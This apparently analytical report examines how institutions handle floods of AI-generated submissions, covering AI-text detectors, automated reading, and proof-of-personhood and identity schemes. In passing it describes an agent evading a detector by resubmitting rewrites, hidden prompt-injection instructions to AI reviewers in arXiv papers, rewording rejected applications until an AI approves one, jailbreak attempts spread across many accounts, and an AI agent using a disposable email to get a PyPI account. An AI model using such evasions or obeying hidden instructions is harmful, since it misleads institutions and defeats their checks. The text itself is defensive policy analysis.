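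Institutions may also be reluctant to use the penalties they have. CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) reports that Connecticut lets officials ignore a vexatious requester for up to a year, but that its agency has rarely applied the rule. British employment tribunals gained the power to fine employers for serious breaches of workers' rights, but Ford counts only 18 such orders in three years, of which employers paid 12. Staff must investigate each case and defend any penalty on appeal, and they have little time for this when their institution is overwhelmed by submissions.

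### Detectors and the tools that beat them

Many institutions respond to AI writing with software that tries to detect it. In Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders call this an arms race that defenders can't permanently win. They doubt that any editor or program will remain able to distinguish human writing from machine writing. A magazine that wants only human work may eventually have to limit submissions to authors it trusts, which would shut out unknown writers.

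Retries also help a writer get past an automated detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written drafts, and an agent can test its drafts on a copy of the detector before submitting one. If each rewrite has an independent 10% chance of passing, the agent has about a 90% chance of getting a passing draft within 22 attempts. The institution can't penalize the failed drafts because it never sees them.

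People who do their own writing can't do much about a false accusation of using AI. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average. OpenAI withdrew its own detector that year. In the company's tests, it had recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

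Newer detectors can do much better. The one that Shah and Levy used on American court complaints flagged only one of 800 from before 2023. But even a small error rate affects many people in a large system. If German jobcentres checked half a million objections, all written by people, a detector with an error rate of one in 800 would wrongly flag 625 of them, and one with an error rate of 9% would wrongly flag 45,000.

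For many institutions, even a perfect AI detector wouldn't identify which submissions to reject. Someone who can't write good German may use AI to explain, truthfully, that the jobcentre miscalculated their rent. Rejecting the letter because AI wrote it would punish the person who most needed help. Schneier and Sanders make a similar point about job applications and letters to politicians, noting that wealthy people have always been able to pay for help with writing. They think AI should make that help available to everyone, but they object to using it for fraud, such as when a lobbyist passes off generated letters as the views of many different people.

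AI can also read submissions for their content, but this gives senders something new to attack. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers on arXiv with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as "give only positive reviews". Some of the instructions were in white text or tiny print that a human reader would miss. Removing hidden text before the AI reads the paper would stop this trick, but a misleading argument in visible text may also fool the model.

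### When cheap reading restores the balance

Automated reading can keep a flood of submissions from using up staff time, though it doesn't stop anyone from submitting. US agencies already use software to group similar comments, which leaves officials with far fewer to read.

For example, supporters of a Sydney go-kart track recently used AI to help them send the city council 3,682 submissions, totalling 345,000 words, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. The previous record was 800 submissions. The track's operator boasted that reading them would take staff 45 days, but the submissions averaged only about 94 words, so at 200 words a minute the reading would take less than four working days. Recording, sorting and answering each one could take much longer, though software could do a lot of that work.

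RadicalxChange, which works on new methods of democratic decision-making, opposes fees and caps because they don't distinguish a bot campaign from a resident who has finally managed to put a concern into words. It recommends software that looks for positions with support from groups that otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters with the same message then count as one view held by one group. To manipulate the result, a campaign would have to invent people with many different opinions who agree on its main point. An AI model could probably do this, so RadicalxChange also wants checks on where submissions came from.

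Automated reading could suit a consultation, where officials want to know what people think and why, but not benefit claims, because 10,000 people with the same complaint about their rent payments are each owed a separate decision. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Much of the work at these institutions begins after somebody has read the submission.

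Reading an information request may take a minute, but an official then has to find the documents and decide what to release. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told Parliament that it assesses an average of about 175 pages per request, and that a person must consider the sensitive ones carefully. Almost 20% of US federal agencies use machine learning or AI to process requests, according to CJR, for instance to search for records or suggest what to black out. These tools save the receiver much more work than software that only reads the request. An agency can also avoid some of the work by publishing records that people often ask for.

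Letting AI make the decision as well would save the most time, but applicants could then reword and resubmit applications that the software had rejected. If it wrongly approves 1% of the reworded versions, an agent that submits 100 of them will probably get one through. The institution would need to recognise the versions as the same application, or check every approval against facts that rewording can't change.

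The law often rules out full automation. EU data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by software, with exceptions that include decisions a law specifically authorises. In Australia, a bill introduced in September 2026 would generally prevent government bodies from automating discretionary judgments, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Australians have reason to be cautious because an earlier automated scheme, Robodebt, demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom didn't owe the money.

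When a person must make each decision, software can only shorten the preparation. Suppose an official needs 60 minutes for a claim, 40 to prepare it and 20 to decide it. If software does all the preparation, the office can handle three times as many claims with the same staff. If claims then rise fivefold, the office will fall behind, and making the software cheaper or faster won't help.

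## Can proof of identity or personhood replace effort?

A limit per account is weak when one person can open many accounts. In the first section's example, three tries gave an attacker a 3% chance of getting through, and 100 accounts with three tries each gave 95%. If the service could make sure that every account belonged to a different person, the attacker would have to find 99 more people to reach 95%, however long the agent ran. The strength of the limit therefore depends on how hard it is to get another identity.

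| Method | What it proves | Who issues it | How someone can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government digital identity | Which legal person is acting | A state | Steal or borrow a login, or enrol with fake documents |
| Personhood credential | The holder is a person with no other credential from that issuer | A government, charity or company | Borrow credentials, or get one from each issuer |
| World ID | The holder is a person whose eyes the system hasn't scanned before | World, a private project | Pay people to enrol and hand over access |
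| Device attestation | The device is genuine and runs approved software | The manufacturer | Buy or rent more devices |
| Signed agent identifier | Which company or person an agent works for | The agent's operator or an identity service | Leave the agent unsigned and pass it off as a person |

### Government identity

More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, according to Schmitz and colleagues, though some systems are much more mature than others. A service that uses digital identity can automatically enforce a limit per claimant. It can also fill in details the government already holds, which leaves honest applicants with less to do, whereas a fee only makes applying harder.

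The limit is only as reliable as the check at enrolment. Some services ask for a selfie with a driving licence. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues warn that AI can fake such a picture, and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports. Some passports and identity cards contain a chip with data that the state has cryptographically signed, which is much harder to fake.

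The European Union's digital identity wallet is a phone app for proving who you are and storing documents such as a driving licence or disability certificate. The law behind it took effect in May 2024 and requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026, according to the European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 members would miss the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official as saying in December that practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

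The wallet will be optional, so a public service that accepted nothing else would shut out everyone who chose not to have one. The EU has a separate app for proving age, which the European Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026) describes as ready for countries to deploy. The app protects privacy by sharing very little, but proving that someone is an adult doesn't stop them from opening 100 accounts.

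### One credential per person

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and unique person, and it is designed not to reveal who they are. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace what the holder does with it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

The issuer can check for duplicates using identity documents or biometrics such as fingerprints. It can also use a "web of trust", in which existing members vouch for newcomers. Vouching is good evidence that somebody exists but weaker evidence that they haven't enrolled before, since a person with two separate circles of friends may get two credentials.

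Suppose a US agency wants to accept one comment per person on a rule about water heaters, without learning anyone's name. It could work like this:

1. A resident enrols once. Her phone creates a long random secret, *s*, and a public key that matches it. The issuer checks that she hasn't enrolled before and adds the public key to a list. The secret stays on her phone.

2. When she comments, her phone calculates a pseudonym, n = H(s, rule). *H* is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.

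3. The phone sends *n* with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that she knows the secret behind one of the keys on the list, and that *n* comes from that secret and this rule.

4. The agency checks the proof and searches its records for *n*. If *n* isn't there, the agency stores it and accepts the comment.

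If she comments on the rule again, her phone can only produce the same *n*, so the agency rejects the second comment. She can't make up a new *n*, because the proof would fail. On another rule or website, the same secret gives a different pseudonym, so nobody can match the two. Adler and colleagues call a value like *n* a nullifier. Digital cash uses a similar method to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

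Lost phones are a problem for this design. If the issuer didn't record which key was hers, it can't cancel that key when she loses her phone. If it simply lets her enrol again, she gets a new secret and can comment twice, and so can anyone who falsely reports a loss. The issuer could keep a record linking her to her key, but it would then hold more information about her.

An agency that accepts credentials from three issuers may get three comments from one person. Adler and colleagues think this is an acceptable drawback of giving people a choice of issuer, since a single issuer could exclude anyone it wanted to. Three comments are still far fewer than the 20,000 that one campaign sent to the Los Angeles air regulator.

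### Scanning eyes

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is the best-known attempt to provide proof of personhood worldwide. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human, and World then issues them a World ID (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*).

By July 2026, Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, according to Eightco (2026), an investor in the project. That is about one person in 450 worldwide. The app is available in over 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that people still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human. A website that required a World ID today would therefore turn away nearly everyone.

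Businesses have begun to use World ID anyway. In October, it became available to Zoom's corporate customers as a way to show that a person on a call isn't an AI-generated fake. Torpey points out that some of the first financial firms to sign up, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's digital token, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

### Trusting the device

Device attestation uses hardware inside a phone or computer to let the device's manufacturer vouch for the software running on it. Apple has offered a version since 2022. An Apple device receives a limited batch of one-time tokens, which it can show to websites without letting them link its visits. Anyone who wants many more tokens has to get more devices.

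Google introduced a phone-based check in April 2026 as part of Fraud Defense, its successor to reCAPTCHA. A website that suspects fraud can ask the visitor to scan a QR code with a phone. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, says Google designed the check to make automated fraud "economically unviable".

Whether a phone check can replace effort depends on how many challenges one phone can answer. If a $100 phone answers 1,000 a day for 100 days, it adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each attempt, which is what a solved CAPTCHA cost in 2010. If Google limits each phone to ten a day, the phone adds ten cents to each attempt over the same period.

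The check is also easy to avoid. Google's support page calls it experimental and says that people who can't complete it can click a button for a visual or audio challenge instead, and a bot can presumably click that button too.

Browser makers are working on a method that doesn't depend on approved hardware. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are developing Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. Mozilla's technical account of the design, *PACT*, argues that a website doesn't need to know who its visitors are, or even what software they use, if it can limit how much each one does.

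For example, a company that sells private internet connections could give each paying subscriber a few digital endorsements. When a subscriber visits a shop's website, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential with a hidden balance. The shop can raise the balance if the visitor behaves well and lower it if they don't. It can't see which company endorsed the visitor or link one visit to the next.

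Because of this privacy, the shop can't tell a strong endorsement from a weak one. It has to give every newcomer the same access, in practice the level that suits the weakest endorser it accepts. Mozilla counts email addresses as naturally scarce, but Claude Mythos 5 found a free, disposable one when it needed an account on PyPI. Adler and colleagues also consider email addresses and phone numbers too easy to collect. A shop that accepted endorsements based on email addresses would have to start everyone with very little access.

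PACT also couldn't guarantee one comment per person, because someone with several subscriptions can collect several credentials, but it could slow down bulk abuse. The group began sketching the design in May 2026, and Mozilla says many details and a rigorous security analysis are still to come.

### Agents that say whom they work for

A website may want to admit an agent booking one person's holiday and block one creating 10,000 accounts. Google's Fraud Defense supports Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard in which an agent signs its requests so that a website can check which operator they came from. The signature identifies a company, and a website can block a company whose agents misbehave.

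Other systems tie an agent to a person. World's AgentKit, introduced in March, lets agents act on behalf of verified humans, according to Biometric Update. Under PACT, an agent can carry its user's credentials, so whatever the agent does counts against the user's limit. Adler and colleagues suggest that personhood credentials could also show when several agents belong to the same person, without identifying that person. A seller could then tell that five low bids came from one buyer.

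An agent can avoid being identified by not signing. Adler and colleagues argue that unsigned agents will start to look suspicious, because honest owners will want to identify theirs. But this only works if the website can tell that the visitor is an agent, and Ousat and colleagues found that an agent running in someone's ordinary browser can look just like its owner. The website would therefore have to ask people for credentials too.

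Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World is also working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on ways to show that a human approved an agent's action. This puts a person back into the process but requires little effort from them. At $30 an hour, approving a claim would cost about four cents of a person's time if it took five seconds, compared with $60 for the two hours of writing it.

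### The price of a borrowed identity

People can lend or rent out their credentials, and the rent adds to the cost of each attempt, as the price of an account does.

If an agency accepts one comment per person and a borrowed credential costs $5, a campaign that wants 20,000 false comments has to spend $100,000. Getting them past reCAPTCHA would cost between $2 and $100. The higher cost would stop most pranksters, but the $4.2 million that broadband companies spent on the net neutrality campaign would still buy 840,000 comments, about a tenth of the number they got in 2017.

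Nobody knows how much it would cost to borrow a credential. Adler and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to part with their only credential, and recommend that credentials expire quickly or that issuers regularly check who is using them. They also warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to bots, much as low-paid workers solve CAPTCHAs for spammers.

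The privacy protections may lower the price people charge to lend their credentials. Since each website sees a different pseudonym, a ban on one site doesn't affect the holder's access to others. Someone who never comments on American regulations loses nothing by letting a stranger use their credential to comment, and might accept much less than $5. PACT lets a group of websites share one record of a visitor's behaviour, so misuse on one site can reduce access to all of them. That gives people more reason to be careful, but also makes a mistaken penalty worse.

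Scarce identities can still make some attacks much more expensive. In the earlier example of an AI company that closed accounts after 10% of failed jailbreak attempts, an attacker needed about 100 accounts for each success. If each account required a different person's credential, and borrowing a credential cost $20, each success would cost $2,000. That is too much for most curious teenagers, but not for a criminal group that expects to make $50,000.

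### Real people can flood a service too

Courts generally know who is suing, but this didn't prevent the rise in cases in Germany and the United States. If 10,000 people each use a chatbot to write one lawsuit, the courts still receive 10,000 lawsuits, even if every person proves they are real.

A verified person can also authorise an agent to submit endlessly. A limit per person would stop this, and it suits free trials and public comments, where one per person is usually enough. It suits benefit offices less well, because someone with three separate disputes may need to send a dozen letters. A limit high enough for that person would let everyone else's agent send a dozen too.

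Proof of personhood also doesn't show that a person is sincere or that their claim has merit. A real passenger can send the airline a fake hotel receipt, a resident can sign a letter in return for a gift card, and a romance scammer can prove to be human.

Proof of personhood helps with penalties, because a website can ban someone without knowing their name and recognise them if they try to sign up again. But the website can't fine or sue someone it knows only by a pseudonym. People who broke a rule by accident will also find a ban much harder to escape, so Adler and colleagues want websites to make their rules easy to find and understand beforehand.

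### Privacy, exclusion and control

Many people object to giving a private company a scan of their eyes. Fortune (2025) reported investigations of World's technology in Germany and Argentina, and bans in Spain and Hong Kong. The company replied that it stores no personal or biometric data and that the verification information stays on the holder's phone. Adler and colleagues note that regulators have lifted some restrictions, but also that outsiders can't easily confirm that a proprietary scanner has no hidden way of leaking data. World has published the Orb's design, which helps, but doesn't prove that every Orb follows it.

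Even a perfectly private credential can't stop a website from tracking visitors in other ways, such as by their browser settings. A dishonest website could also claim that a credential needs renewing and ask for a photo of the holder's passport.

Some people would have no credential to show. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping one. Checks that rely on a phone can also exclude people. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reports that Android phones without Google's Play Services software fail the new QR check by default.

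The designers reply that there should be several issuers and another way in for people without a credential. PACT, for instance, would let websites fall back on CAPTCHAs or ordinary accounts. But attackers can use these alternatives too. A bot would only have to solve the CAPTCHA, and removing it would exclude the people who depend on it. A website could give visitors without credentials less access, but that still puts them at a disadvantage.

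Credentials may also discourage people from speaking freely. A dissident may not trust a mathematical guarantee that nobody can trace a comment to them, especially if the government issued the credential. Adler and colleagues accept that fear alone could silence people, that readers might dismiss unverified comments, and that a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. They recommend independent audits and a choice of issuers, but that choice doesn't help people whose government blocks the other issuers.

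Mozilla worries most about control by a few companies. It argues that if websites relied on device attestation, manufacturers could decide which software people may use online, and a new browser would have almost no chance of succeeding. Google abandoned one such proposal, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. PACT would let any website issue endorsements and let each site choose whose to accept. Mozilla concedes that many sites might still rely on the same few companies to manage limits, as they already do for protection against bots.

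The people making the case for personhood credentials have interests of their own. Three of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, though the paper says it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

### Turning up in person

An AI agent can't attend an appointment at a government office. Schmitz and colleagues list in-person requirements among the responses governments can introduce quickly, but warn that such friction deters poorer and more vulnerable people most. Someone who uses a wheelchair or lives three hours from the office may find the appointment harder than filling in the form.

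Requiring people to appear in person every time is much more burdensome than requiring it once. If a visit takes two hours and people value their time at $30 an hour, an airline that required a visit for each claim would deter everyone whose expected payout was less than $60. That would restore the old effort barrier and its unfairness. If people instead make one visit to get a credential and use it 20 times, the visit takes $3 worth of their time per use, and an attacker still needs a different person for every identity.

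Some people can't manage even one visit. An official could enrol them at home, which would cost the government more. A video call would be cheaper, but Adler and colleagues warn that AI can increasingly imitate a live person on video, so the government would again have to worry about fake applicants.
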